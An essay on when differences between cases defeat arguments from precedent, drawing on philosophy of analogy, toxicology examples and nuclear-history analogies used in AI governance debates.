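# When Differences Defeat a Precedent: Testing Historical Analogies in Technology Governance

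## What is an argument from precedent, and what counts as a disanalogy?

An argument from precedent draws a conclusion about a new case from what happened in an old one. Doctors, engineers and generals argue this way, as do people debating how governments should handle a new technology. Nuclear weapons come up especially often as a precedent in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history, on subjects from arms races to reactor safety. Critics of such work tend to reply that the two technologies are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is software with uses across most of the economy. States built the bomb, whereas private companies lead in AI. The bombing of Hiroshima produced broad agreement about the danger of nuclear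 weapons, but no such agreement exists about AI.

Those differences are mostly real, but whether they damage the argument depends on what someone wants the old case to prove.

### The parts of the argument

The old case is the source case and the new one is the target case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out the argument from analogy, the most familiar way of using a precedent, in three lines:

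1. The source case is similar to the target case in certain known respects.
2. The source case has some further feature.
3. Therefore the target case also has that feature, or one like it.

Both premises of an argument from precedent can be true and its conclusion false, which is why differences between the two cases can threaten the argument. A disanalogy is any respect in which the cases differ, so even two treaties signed in different years have one.

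For example, toxicologists feed a drug to rats partly to learn whether it might cause cancer in people. The rats are the source case, the patients are the target case, and cancer is the inferred feature. The shared features are what make rats worth using. Rats live longer than mice and develop a wider variety of tumours, which resemble human ones in form, according to Nohmi, Masumura and Toyoda-Hokaiwado (2017), in *Transgenic rat models for mutagenesis and carcinogenesis*.

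Rats have tails and people don't, but that difference is no reason to discount a liver tumour in a rat, because the tail plays no part in what a drug does to the liver. A difference in metabolism, the chemistry by which the body breaks a drug down, can defeat the inference from rats to people. Tamoxifen, which doctors prescribe worldwide against breast cancer, is a strong liver carcinogen in rats, but *Molecular mechanisms of tamoxifen-associated endometrial cancer (Review)* reports that the risk of liver cancer is minimal in women who take it. A prediction of liver tumours in women based only on the rat results would therefore have been largely wrong. Rat livers carry an enzyme that turns one of the drug's breakdown products into a compound that reacts with DNA, and *Bioactivation of food genotoxicants 5-hydroxymethylfurfural and furfuryl alcohol by sulfotransferases* cites tamoxifen as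 an example of how much species differ in enzymes of this family.

A difference between two cases can look striking and still be irrelevant. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a synthetic compound made the tails of mice curl into an S shape, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound would also dull pain as morphine does. It did, and it worked in people too, so their lack of tails was not a relevant difference. The philosopher Paul Bartha has a theory of which differences count. Roughly, a relevant difference affects whatever produced the outcome in the source case.

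### Known likenesses, known differences and the rest

In *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) gave likenesses and differences their standard names. He called the respects in which two cases agree the positive analogy, and the respects in which they differ the negative analogy. He also distinguished the full analogy between two cases from the part that anyone actually knows. The philosopher Mary Hesse took up these terms in the 1960s and set the two cases side by side in columns. A third class, the neutral analogy, covers features of the source case whose counterpart in the target case nobody has yet established.

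| Feature | Rats | Women taking tamoxifen | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A liver that breaks down the drug | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| A tail | Yes | No | Negative |
| A gall bladder | No | Yes | Negative |
| Liver chemistry that readily makes the drug attack DNA | Yes | Apparently not | Neutral until someone compares the species, then negative |

The gall bladder example comes from *Causal Disanalogy I* (LaFollette and Shanks, 1996), a critique of using animal experiments to make predictions about people. The gall bladder is a larger anatomical difference than a variant enzyme, but it appears to matter less for this conclusion.

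Many precedents fail in the last row. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that light resembled sound and water waves. Sound travels through air and water waves through water, so they inferred that light must also travel through a medium, which they called the ether. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, lists this among the classic failures of analogy and notes that it looked quite strong until physicists had further facts. The analogy failed because of a difference they had not yet discovered, rather than one they knew about and ignored.

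The neutral class is large for a technology that changes as fast as AI, so someone can list every known difference between AI and an earlier technology and still miss the one that determines whether the precedent applies. The sorting also goes out of date. Hatz notes that writers on AI have moved from comparisons with the early atomic years to comparisons with later treaties and regulators, and that the most relevant comparison may shift faster than researchers can publish.

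### Four uses of a precedent

The same source case can serve quite different arguments. *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research* distinguishes between using animal tests to make predictions about people and using them only to suggest hypotheses that other research must then check. A difference between the species undermines the first use much more than the second. In policy debates, people use precedents in at least four ways.

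People may use a precedent to forecast. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Ord concluded, as Hatz reports, that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they have very powerful systems. In Ord's view, even with security as tight as at the bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, key ideas would leak, rivals would stay close behind, and little time would remain for it. Forecasting is a demanding use of a precedent, because whatever caused the leaks in the 1940s, or something with the same effect, has to be present in the new case.

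A second use of precedent is to show that something is possible. Between 1944 and 1951, leading scientists and officials proposed that nations hand over atomic technology to an international body, and governments seriously considered the idea. Researchers cite this to show that similarly ambitious proposals for AI could get a hearing. One case is enough to establish that governments have considered such a proposal, and the differences between plutonium and software don't change that. But this is a limited claim. Governments did not adopt the proposals, and concluding that AI proposals are likely to get a hearing requires a further inference. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton devised questions for testing inferences of that kind, from an example to a more general claim.

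A precedent can also supply a template for an institution, and a difference can weaken the analogy for some of the institution's functions more than others. In 2023 three leaders of the AI company OpenAI proposed an international oversight body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Inspectors can look for nuclear material because it is physical, but many critics doubt that anyone could monitor diffuse and fast-changing software that way. This objection weakens the case for modeling inspections on the agency's, but it applies much less to the agency's other work, such as setting standards or sharing research.

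Finally, a precedent can serve as a warning. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. They infer that AI proposals that lock in one country's lead will also look unfair to its rivals.

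Hatz argues that several of these uses, including warning, do not rely on similarities between the domains, so critics who list differences miss their value. This seems right about the existence claim but too generous about the warning. The lesson of the Baruch Plan carries over only if rivals in AI would view a leader's proposal with the same suspicion, which is a similarity between governments rather than technologies. Hatz allows that these uses need some minimal common ground. Her warnings also include cases where the lesson is the disanalogy itself, because some difference would make a successful nuclear policy fail for AI.

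### What it means to defeat an argument

Reasoning from precedent is defeasible. It can make a conclusion reasonable to believe, but new information can make it reasonable to give up that conclusion even though every premise is still true. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock divides such information into two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the premises do not support the conclusion, but it gives no reason to think the conclusion is false.

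Pollock uses an example about swans to distinguish rebutting from undercutting. A black swan rebuts the claim that all swans are white because it shows that the claim is false. Now suppose that Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white, and Simon, whom the listener trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark undercuts Herbert's report by removing it as a reason to believe anything about swans. It doesn't show that all swans are white, because Herbert may have been right by accident.

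A disanalogy usually works like Simon's remark. The tamoxifen case contains both kinds of defeater, which are easy to confuse. The enzyme in rat livers undercuts the inference from rats to women by removing a reason to expect liver tumours in women. The records of women who took the drug rebut the prediction of liver tumours, because they show very little liver cancer. A biochemist who knew only about the enzyme would have had grounds to stop relying on the rat result, but not yet to declare human livers safe. The enzyme would certainly not have shown that the drug causes no cancer of any kind in women. *Development of novel and safer anti-breast cancer agents, SS1020 and SS5020* reports that several epidemiological studies found tamoxifen raised the incidence of endometrial cancer, which affects the lining of the womb, to two or three times that in the placebo group.

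LaFollette and Shanks argue that researchers cannot know, before testing on people, whether there is a causally relevant difference between animals and people, so the predictive value of the animal test remains uncertain. They do not claim that animals and people always react differently.

Some differences do more than undercut an argument from precedent. Norton draws from Hesse the case in which a known difference tends to prevent the outcome in the target case. For example, mouse livers efficiently neutralise aflatoxin, a poison from mould, and human livers do not. *Aflatoxin B1* uses this difference to explain why mice resist the liver cancer the poison causes and people are highly susceptible. If someone argues from people to mice, the difference rebuts the argument because it is a positive reason to expect no tumours in mice. If someone argues instead that the poison must be safe for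 people because mice stay healthy, the same difference undercuts the argument, but other evidence is needed to show that people are in danger.

The same holds in technology policy. If someone argues that society adapted safely to earlier inventions and will therefore adapt to AI, a relevant difference between AI and those inventions removes that reason for confidence, but it doesn't prove that disaster will follow. Other arguments may still support the conclusion strongly, or not at all.

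In Pollock's theory, a defeater can itself be defeated, which restores the first argument. If a third person shows that Simon is a liar, Herbert's report counts again. Similarly, a defender can restore an argument from precedent by showing that the difference does not affect the outcome, or that something else in the target case serves the same function.

### Two replies that settle nothing

Any two cases differ, so the mere existence of a difference cannot count against a particular precedent. Keynes called an argument without troublesome differences a perfect analogy, and thought it would have little practical use because a new case that shared every feature of the old ones would be identical with one of them. To learn anything about a new case from an old one, people have to accept some differences and judge which ones they can ignore.

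David Hume held that any departure from similarity weakens the evidence in proportion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this kind of counting because some differences, like some similarities, have no bearing on the conclusion. For example, LaFollette and Shanks accept that if concentrated sulphuric acid destroys a rat's tissue, it will destroy human tissue too, because chemists know what such an acid does to organic compounds in general. They do not accept the same inference about years of exposure to traces of acid, because the details of each species' biology matter there, even though rats and people differ just as much in both cases.

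Differences among the source cases can strengthen an argument from precedent. According to Keynes, a generalisation is better supported when its instances have less in common beyond the features it mentions, because there are fewer other ways to explain their shared outcome. A pattern that held for nuclear weapons, aircraft and pesticides would have better support than one that held for three nuclear treaties.

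Defenders of a precedent also have a stock reply, which is that no analogy is perfect. This is true, but it does not address the difference that the critic has named. The psychologist Robert Thouless, whom Norton quotes, observed that even the most successful analogies in science break down at some point, and he took this as a reason for caution. A toxicologist who hears about the rat enzyme and replies that no animal model is perfect has not answered the objection. Answering it would require evidence that human livers activate tamoxifen by some other route.

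LaFollette and Shanks want evidence that no causally relevant difference exists before anyone extrapolates with confidence, and they concede that a full causal match is an incredibly strong condition even within one species. Taken literally, this standard would probably rule out every precedent in politics. A more workable standard is that the critic must name a difference and say how it would change the outcome, and the defender must answer on that point. Simply saying that AI is not uranium does not meet this standard. A critic could meet it by pointing out that uranium gives off radiation that inspectors can detect, while computer chips do not. That difference counts against a plan to find hidden chips, but not against the claim that governments once considered giving up the bomb.

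## When does a difference between two cases matter?

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that there might be life on other planets because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on their axes, and several have moons. But Mars, for example, is colder than the Earth and has tiny moons. Since then, researchers have repeatedly changed their minds about which of these differences count against the argument, often because they had learned more about what life needs.

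### Why counting fails

One way to judge Reid's argument is to count the likenesses and differences. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion, and logic textbooks often give similar advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates its objection to counting with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein.

Two swans can have the same colour, and two line segments can have the same length. These relations have the same logical properties. For example, if one swan matches a second in colour and the second matches a third, the first matches the third, and the same is true of line segments and length. Swans of the same colour commonly live in groups. Under the counting rule, this would be some evidence that line segments of equal length also come in groups, which is absurd.

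It is also unclear what counts as one difference. A critic of Reid could count the cold on Mars as a single difference or count the temperature of every crater separately. The other textbook guidelines can conflict. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument suggestive because its conclusion was modest, while Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets.

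A single difference can outweigh any number of similarities. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) reproduces Mary Hesse's example of someone wondering whether people live on the moon. The Earth and the moon are both round, but the moon has no atmosphere, which seems enough to show that no one lives there. Hesse's rule for such cases is that an argument from analogy fails if the target case is known to lack an essential property of the source case.

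What is essential depends on the conclusion being drawn. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and inferred that they were mountain tops catching the sun, as happens on Earth at dawn. The moon's lack of air, if anything, helps this argument because, as Norton explains in *The Material Theory of Induction*, Galileo had to assume that no dense vapour was bending the light to create something like mirages. The same lack of air defeats the other argument from the Earth to the moon.

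### Bartha's test

Paul Bartha's answer is to begin with the source case alone and work out why the outcome happened there. Bartha calls the link between the known features and the outcome the prior association. There must also be what he calls potential for generalisation, meaning that the same kind of link could hold in the target case. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, breaks the test down roughly as follows:

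1. State the link between the known features of the source case and its outcome.
2. Pick out the critical factors, which are the features that play an essential part in that link.
3. Find the counterpart of each critical factor in the target case.
4. Check that the target case is known to have at least one of these counterparts, and is not known to lack any of them.

Bartha illustrates this with geometry, where the link is a proof. Of all rectangles with a fixed perimeter, the square has the largest area. If the sides are x and y, then x + y equals some constant c, and the area is x(c − x). Calculus shows that this is largest when x = c/2, which makes the sides equal. The critical factors are the formulas for area and perimeter, the fixed perimeter, and the calculus test for a maximum. Each has a counterpart for a box whose edges have a fixed total length, and the counterpart of the calculus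 test is a test for functions of two variables. So it is plausible that the largest such box is a cube. Boxes and rectangles differ in almost every basic respect, but none of the differences obviously breaks the proof.

The same steps apply to Toby Ord's forecast that key ideas will leak from AI developers as they leaked from the Manhattan Project. The link is roughly that many people knew the secrets, some of them sympathised with a rival state, and the rival had the skill to use what it received. A critic could challenge the first of these conditions by showing that only a dozen people at an AI company know the important ideas, but none of the three is challenged by the objection that the bomb was hardware and AI is software.

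An unknown factor does not defeat the argument at this stage. When Reid wrote, nobody knew whether Mars had liquid water, so the argument could pass. Easwaran's review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning* traces how later discoveries affected the analogy. On Earth an atmosphere and liquid water seem essential to life, so the analogy became much weaker when researchers found that Mars lacked them. It recovered, at least for ancient life, when they found that Mars had once had both. The low temperature stopped looking like a relevant difference after biologists discovered life in Antarctic ice and rocks. Even the size of the moons may turn out to be critical, because some researchers conjecture that life began in tide pools, and the moons of Mars are too small to raise tides.

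Two of those changes came from research on the Earth. Learning more about a precedent can therefore change which differences matter, even if nobody learns anything new about the target case. This is one reason to study a precedent's history in some detail before arguing about how well it fits AI.

### What is critical depends on the kind of link

Bartha distinguishes four kinds of link: predictive, explanatory, functional and correlative.

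A predictive link runs from causes to effects. In animals, beta-blockers change the heart rate by blocking the receptors for adrenaline. Adrenaline affects the human heart in the same way, so it is reasonable to expect the drugs to work in people. The causes that contribute to the effect are critical, so the argument would fail if the human heart lacked those receptors. The target case can also contain something the source case lacked that blocks the effect, so when the link is only probable, Bartha also requires a check for counteracting causes. Ord's forecast is predictive, so a critic could attack it by showing that AI companies lack the conditions that produced the leaks, or that they have a new safeguard that would prevent leaks.

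Explanatory arguments run the other way, from similar effects to a similar cause. In 1769 Joseph Priestley considered why there is no electrical force inside a hollow charged sphere. A hollow sphere of matter also exerts no gravitational force on objects inside it, because gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Priestley therefore suggested that electrical force obeys the same kind of law. For such an argument to work, the proposed cause must, if real, produce the observed effect in the target case. Electrical charges can repel each other and masses do not, but this difference does not weaken the argument, because an inverse square law would still make the forces cancel inside the sphere.

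Some nineteenth-century physicists compared the light hydrogen gives off with the notes of a tuning fork, and looked for frequencies in whole-number ratios. In Bartha's view, the argument was reasonable until there was convincing evidence that the frequencies did not fit such ratios.

Functional arguments infer what something is for. The Moche people of ancient Peru made clay pots with odd marks on the necks. Potters in Peru today use such marks to tell their pots apart when they share a kiln, so archaeologists inferred that the old marks also showed ownership. The marks serve a purpose, and that purpose is why potters make them, so the dependence goes in both directions. Holyoak, Lee and Lu (2010) describe this reasoning as an inference that a similar cause may have operated in the target case. On that reading, the argument depends on what gave the marks their purpose, so proof that every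 Moche potter had a private kiln would damage it, but a difference in the clay would not.

The weakest kind of link is a bare correlation. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembles laboratory electricity, including its colour, its crooked path and its sulphurous smell. Metal points attract laboratory electricity, and Franklin thought they would probably attract lightning too. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and attraction to metal points, so he could not say which of the twelve mattered, and he asked for an experiment.

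Correlative precedents are hard to defend in policy because experiments are often impossible. Someone might argue, for example, that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment because earlier waves of automation did not. If a critic points out a difference between AI and those earlier waves, the speaker has no good way to dismiss it unless they can explain why the earlier waves turned out that way.

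### How much the test can establish

If an argument passes Bartha's test, its conclusion is worth taking seriously but not necessarily probable. Easwaran worried about how little the test demands, since one shared critical feature is enough if no critical difference is known. He was mostly reassured by Bartha's comparison with buying a used car. Suppose a buyer is considering a red 2006 Toyota Prius, and the next car on the list is described only as a red Toyota. It would be odd to rule out the second car, which for all the buyer knows is just as good, or to buy it without asking more. Bartha assesses an argument's strength at a further stage, based on the strength of the link, the extent of the likeness and whether other cases support the same conclusion.

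Norton calls Bartha's theory the best-developed account of analogy he has found in philosophy, but doubts that any general scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones. To apply the test to a causal link, someone must already know how to recognise causes, and similar problems arise for the other links. Norton would rather look for the particular fact that connects the two cases. This works well for Galileo's analogy, because light casts shadows in the same way on the Earth and the moon. Bartha replies that he never meant to offer a complete logic, and that people often discover the connecting fact only at the end of an inquiry, whereas an analogy is most useful earlier.

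For policy precedents, Bartha's argument seems stronger than Norton's. If everyone agreed on a general fact about how states respond to dangerous technologies, nobody would need to argue from the Baruch Plan. But Norton is right that the test cannot replace knowledge of the cases. Two people can follow its steps faithfully and still disagree about why Soviet spies succeeded. Easwaran similarly complains that Bartha leaves part of the evaluation to "good judgment".

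### Predicting an outcome and demanding consistency

Many people who cite a precedent are arguing that it would be unfair or inconsistent to treat the new case differently, rather than predicting what will happen. The philosopher Trudy Govier distinguishes a priori analogies, which are arguments for treating similar cases alike, from inductive analogies, which are predictions about one case based on what happened in another.

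In an a priori analogy, the source case can be imaginary. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson asked readers to imagine waking up in a hospital, connected to a famous violinist with failing kidneys. Music fanatics have kidnapped the reader, and the violinist will die unless the reader's kidneys clean his blood for nine months. Most people think it would be wrong to force the reader to stay. Thomson argues that it must then also be wrong to force a woman who is pregnant through rape to continue the pregnancy. Her argument does not require that such a kidnapping ever happened, although an invented case would be useless as evidence for a prediction.

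The same difference can matter to one type of analogy and not to the other. If the reader had volunteered, a doctor predicting whether the violinist will survive could ignore this, because it doesn't affect how well the reader's kidneys work. But volunteering makes a large difference to what the reader owes the violinist.

A difference can also be irrelevant. In *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Co.*, a passenger sued over money stolen from his cabin, and the court held the company liable because innkeepers are liable for their guests' belongings. Unlike an inn, a boat moves, which could well affect how often thefts happen, because a thief cannot leave before the next landing. But this difference seems to have no bearing on whether a business that lets people sleep on its premises should look after their property.

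Arguments about AI can confuse how well a rule would work with what companies owe the public. Suppose a government makes chemical companies report accidents, and someone proposes the same rule for AI companies. A critic points out that an AI company can move abroad more easily than a chemical plant can. This is a reason to doubt that the rule would work as well, but not to think that AI companies owe the public less information.

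Philosophers disagree about what makes a priori analogies work. Bruce Waller thinks that they depend on a principle. People agree about the violinist case, and the best explanation is that nobody has to sustain a life if they have done nothing to take on that obligation. The principle also covers pregnancy after rape, so consistency requires the same verdict. Once someone has stated the principle, the likeness between the cases adds nothing to the argument. Govier objects that people usually reason directly from one case to another, and often sense an important resemblance without being able to spell it out. Liao (2024), in *The Distinctiveness Problem of Analogical Arguments*, defends the view that likenesses contribute something of their own to these arguments, but grants that a stated principle is easier to evaluate than a vague resemblance. Botting (2017), in *The Cumulative Force of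 Analogies*, defends readings like Waller's against most objections, yet accepts that further examples seem to make an argument stronger, which is hard to explain if the argument rests entirely on a single principle.

Govier may well be right about how people think, but in a public dispute it is better to follow Waller and state the principle, because then everyone can check whether a difference falls under it. In the violinist case, the principle is about taking on obligations, so it clearly matters whether the person volunteered, but not whether the violinist is famous.

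### Comparing only the doubtful steps

For predictions, the practical problem is finding out whether a critical difference exists. In an example from Reiss (2017), an increase in the money supply tends to raise prices, but only under certain monetary and banking arrangements. Anyone applying this finding to another country has to compare the two countries' arrangements. Comparing the countries in every respect would be impossible, and mostly a waste of time.

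The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a method, comparative process tracing, for deciding what to compare. Researchers work out the chain of steps that led to the outcome in the source case, then compare only the steps where the target case is likely to differ in a way that matters. Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in rats but that mice resist. Scientists had known for decades that people exposed to it had more liver cancer, but this was a correlation, and testing the poison on people would have been unethical. They needed to know whether people were more like rats or mice.

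*Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, describes a comparison of how mice, rats and people process aflatoxin, which happens in two phases. Phase I is similar in all three species but faster in mice, so researchers who stopped there might have expected mice to be at least as vulnerable as rats. Mice are protected because phase II neutralises the poison, which it does much less well in rats and people. In rats, what remains attaches to guanine in the DNA of liver cells, and these cells have unusually frequent mutations of one particular kind. Researchers found the same kind of mutation in human cells in the laboratory and in the active cancer genes of rats given the poison, but not in those of untreated rats. Steel concludes that the rat is a better model for people than the mouse.

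Mice are not completely safe from aflatoxin, which can cause tumours in infant mice. The example shows only that rats are a better guide than mice, not that either is a good guide in every respect.

Critics of animal research object to all such methods with an argument Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that rats are a suitable model, researchers must know that the poison works the same way in people. But if they already knew how it works in people, they would not need the rats. LaFollette and Shanks's demand for evidence that no relevant difference exists leads to the same problem.

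Steel replies that partial knowledge of the target case can be enough. Researchers can skip steps where they have no reason to expect a significant difference. They can also compare only a later step if any difference at an earlier one would have to show up there. For example, they can examine DNA damage instead of observing every reaction in a human liver, if the damage shows how those reactions turned out.

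We may be able to learn something from a comparison even when the two cases differ in a relevant way. *Models and mechanisms* treats explaining how this is possible as a basic challenge for any account of extrapolation from animals. Trott notes that more aflatoxin attached to human DNA than to rat DNA. The effect in rats might therefore be a minimum for the effect in people. But the comparison was between human cells in a dish and cells in live rats, which could account for some of the gap.

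Steel's reply seems right for toxicology, but it depends on knowing where differences are likely to arise. Toxicologists know to check metabolism because they have compared many chemicals in many species. People who study how states control dangerous technologies have far fewer cases to learn from, and they often have no late stage to examine. For an AI treaty that does not exist yet, they can compare only early steps, such as who has an interest in signing, so they may miss a difference further along.

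Social systems can also change in response to the policy itself. Steel describes an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that the anthropologist James Scott had studied. The project allowed villagers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first rich and poor both benefited. But farmers now had to harvest the first crop quickly to plant the second, and landowners found it better to rent harvesting machines than to hire workers. Poorer villagers' wages suffered, and landowners no longer had a reason to keep workers loyal with feasts and bonuses. Someone who understood the village accurately before the project could still have got the long-run effect wrong. A precedent can similarly mislead if governments copy an old policy and the people it covers adapt.

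### How much a difference changes a forecast

A difference may make a mechanism less likely to operate without ruling it out. A simple calculation, which is the author's own and uses invented numbers, shows how much such a difference should matter.

Let s be the chance that the mechanism operates in the target case. Let p be the chance of the outcome if it does, and q the chance of the outcome if it does not. Then:

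probability of the outcome = s·p + (1 − s)·q

Suppose the outcome is that an AI company's key ideas reach a rival state within five years, and the mechanism, as in the Manhattan Project, is that sympathetic insiders pass on secrets. Let p be 0.8, and let q be 0.2 because the ideas might get out in some other way, such as hacking. If s is 0.9, the probability of the outcome is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Then a critic shows that AI researchers feel much less sympathy for the rival than some physicists felt for the Soviet Union, which lowers s to 0.4. The probability falls to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44.

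This difference would not make the analogy fail the first stage of Bartha's test, because nobody knows that the mechanism is absent. But it does change the probability of a leak from likely to slightly less likely than not.

The drop equals the change in s multiplied by the gap between p and q, here 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If p and q are equal, the drop is zero. This would happen if hackers were as likely to get the ideas as spies, so that the secrets were equally unsafe with or without disloyal staff. A critic could then be completely right about the history and psychology of spying without affecting the forecast.

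Even if the critic undercuts the analogy by showing that the mechanism cannot operate at all, the probability falls only to q, not to zero. If q is 0.7, the ideas will probably leak anyway, for reasons unrelated to the Manhattan Project. The source case usually provides little evidence about q, because the mechanism was operating there, so q has to be estimated from other evidence. The formula also holds p and q fixed, but a real difference between the cases might change them. For example, better computer security would lower q even if it did nothing about spies.

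### Differences that strengthen an argument

If the outcome is less likely when the mechanism operates (p is smaller than q), a difference that lowers s makes the outcome more likely. With p at 0.2 and q at 0.8, lowering s from 0.9 to 0.4 raises its probability from 0.26 to 0.56.

A modern version of Reid's argument is that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in the frozen lakes of Antarctica. But those microbes live there despite the cold, which makes life harder. Mars was probably warmer about 3.5 billion years ago, which made it less like Antarctica than it is now. Even so, the Antarctic microbes give more support to the idea of life on ancient Mars than to the idea of life there today.

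The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example against the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of analogy. In Gentner's original theory, an analogy is stronger when more of a connected system of relations carries over from one case to the other. This is more sophisticated than counting separate features, but it still gives the wrong ranking here because an analogy's strength does not depend on whether a shared feature helps or hinders the outcome.

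Experiments suggest that people can take this into account. Colhoun and Gentner (2009) describe a study in which Lee and Holyoak gave participants descriptions of a source animal with two properties that tended to cause an effect and one that tended to prevent it. When the target animal also had the preventive property, participants rated the two animals as more similar but the effect as less likely. In later work, Holyoak reports that removing a preventive cause can either raise or lower people's confidence, depending on whether it is clear which features of the two cases correspond.

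A difference may strengthen Ord's precedent in the same way. Secrets left Los Alamos despite wartime security. An AI company with looser security is less like Los Alamos, but its secrets are in more danger. Lawyers call this reasoning a fortiori. However, the company may also attract fewer spies than a wartime bomb project did, so a defender who cites the looser security in support of the forecast has to argue that it matters more than the weaker motive to spy.

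## What is the argument-from-example test?

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle described how a speaker might warn a city about Dionysius, who was asking for a bodyguard. Peisistratus, and Theagenes at Megara, had each asked for a bodyguard and used it to become a despot. The speaker concludes that Dionysius is planning the same thing. Aristotle called this an argument from example. He said all the cases are instances of one general principle, that a man who asks for a bodyguard is scheming to become a despot.

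Suppose a supporter of Dionysius replies that Theagenes lived in Megara and Dionysius lives in Syracuse. This difference does not affect the argument, because the principle is about men who ask for bodyguards, wherever they live. But if someone had tried to stab Dionysius the week before, he might be an exception to the principle, because he would have an obvious reason to fear for his life.

In an argument from example, the speaker uses past cases to support a general claim, then applies that claim to the new case. An argument from analogy goes directly from one case to another. Aristotle first says that an example relates part to part, which sounds more like analogy, but when he explains how to refute arguments from example, he describes them as going up to a general proposition and down again. The two-step version is more useful for judging differences because, once the general claim is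 stated, people can check how a difference between the cases affects it.

### Walton's scheme and its questions

Douglas Walton collected common patterns of argument, which he called argumentation schemes, and matched many of them with critical questions that an opponent can ask. *Argumentation Schemes*, the standard collection by Walton, Reed and Macagno, credits this method to Arthur Hastings's 1963 doctoral thesis. Argument from example is one of the schemes people use most. It was among the most prominent patterns in a project that classified arguments from moral debates on the website Kialo, described in *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022).

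The scheme itself is short. One individual has property F and also has property G, so, generally, anything with F has G too. Aberdein (2019), in *Evidence, Proofs, and Derivations*, reproduces it along with Walton's five critical questions, which are roughly:

1. Is it true that the example has both properties?
2. Does it support the generalisation?
3. Is it typical of the cases that the generalisation covers?
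4. How strong is the generalisation?
5. Did special circumstances make the example a poor guide to other cases?

In Aristotle's argument, F is asking for a bodyguard and G is aiming at despotism. Walton's scheme stops at the generalisation, so a speaker drawing a conclusion about Dionysius has to add that Dionysius is asking for a bodyguard.

Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, sorted Walton's questions by function but could not tell what the question about strength was for. It is plausibly a request for clarification rather than an objection, since nobody can say whether an example is good enough without knowing how much the speaker wants to show with it.

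Aberdein, writing about mathematics, points out that an argument from example can meet mathematicians' standards only if "generally" can be replaced with "necessarily". For example, a teacher might draw one triangle and prove that its angles add up to 180 degrees. If the proof never uses the particular lengths of the sides, it works for every triangle. People who cite historical precedents rarely have a comparable proof, but they can claim less than "generally", for instance that something has happened once and is therefore possible.

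### The steps of the test

The argument-from-example test turns Walton's questions into a procedure for judging differences. The name and the order of the steps are the author's own.

1. Write down the general claim that the precedent should support, without naming either the source case or the target case.
2. Note how strong the claim is. It might say that an outcome is possible, common or usual, or that it always happens.
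3. Ask whether the alleged difference makes the example false, so that the source case was never an instance of the claim.
4. Ask whether the difference makes the source case atypical of the cases the claim covers, in a way that matters for a claim of that strength.
5. Ask whether the difference puts the target case outside the claim.

If the difference does none of these things, it does not weaken the argument. If it does any of them, it undercuts the argument at least partly.

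A difference between two cases can make the example false when it comes from a mistake about the source case. For instance, historians dispute whether Ottoman sultans ever banned printing. If none did, the Ottoman case cannot be an example of a successful ban.

Every case is unusual in some way. As in Bartha's theory, an unusual feature matters to a case's typicality only if it helped to produce the outcome. Peisistratus may have had an unusually long beard, for example, but this would matter only if beards helped men to seize power.

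How typical an example needs to be depends on the strength of the claim. One true instance, even a freak one, is enough to show that something is possible. To show that something usually happens, a speaker needs reason to think that it happens in more than half of cases, and a freak instance is almost no help. A claim that something always happens is the easiest to refute, because a single exception is enough.

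### One difference at three strengths

Suppose that in the 1990s three companies invented a cheap industrial laser that could blind people. They agreed to keep it off the market for two years while they worked out a safety standard, and all three kept their word. Someone now cites the laser makers to support a similar delay by AI companies. A critic replies that the three factories stood in one small town, where each company could see the others' lorries come and go. AI companies work in several countries and cannot watch each other this way.

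| Claim about rival companies that agree to hold back a profitable product for safety | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|
| It is possible for them to keep the agreement | Idle. The laser makers did keep it, and being neighbours doesn't change that |
| They commonly keep it | Damaging. The town made cheating easy to spot, so the speaker needs cases from other industries as well |
| They usually keep it | Fatal. Most rivals are not neighbours, so this case says very little about most agreements |

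Even in the last argument, the difference undercuts the support for the claim without showing that the claim is false. If the speaker could point to thirty agreements among scattered companies, twenty-five of which were kept, the claim might be quite well supported without the laser makers.

The critic could also try to attack the weakest claim by saying that companies can keep such agreements only when they can watch each other. If so, it would still be possible for rival companies in general to keep an agreement, but perhaps not for AI companies. However, this is a new general claim, and the critic needs evidence for it. The laser makers' success isn't evidence for it, because it doesn't show what happens when companies are far apart.

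The speaker might respond by narrowing the claim to say that a few rivals usually keep such agreements when they can watch each other closely. The laser makers may then be a typical case, but the claim no longer covers AI companies. The same difference now bears on the question about the target case instead of the one about typicality. The narrower claim is more useful for policy because it suggests that AI companies would need some way of checking on each other to keep such an agreement.

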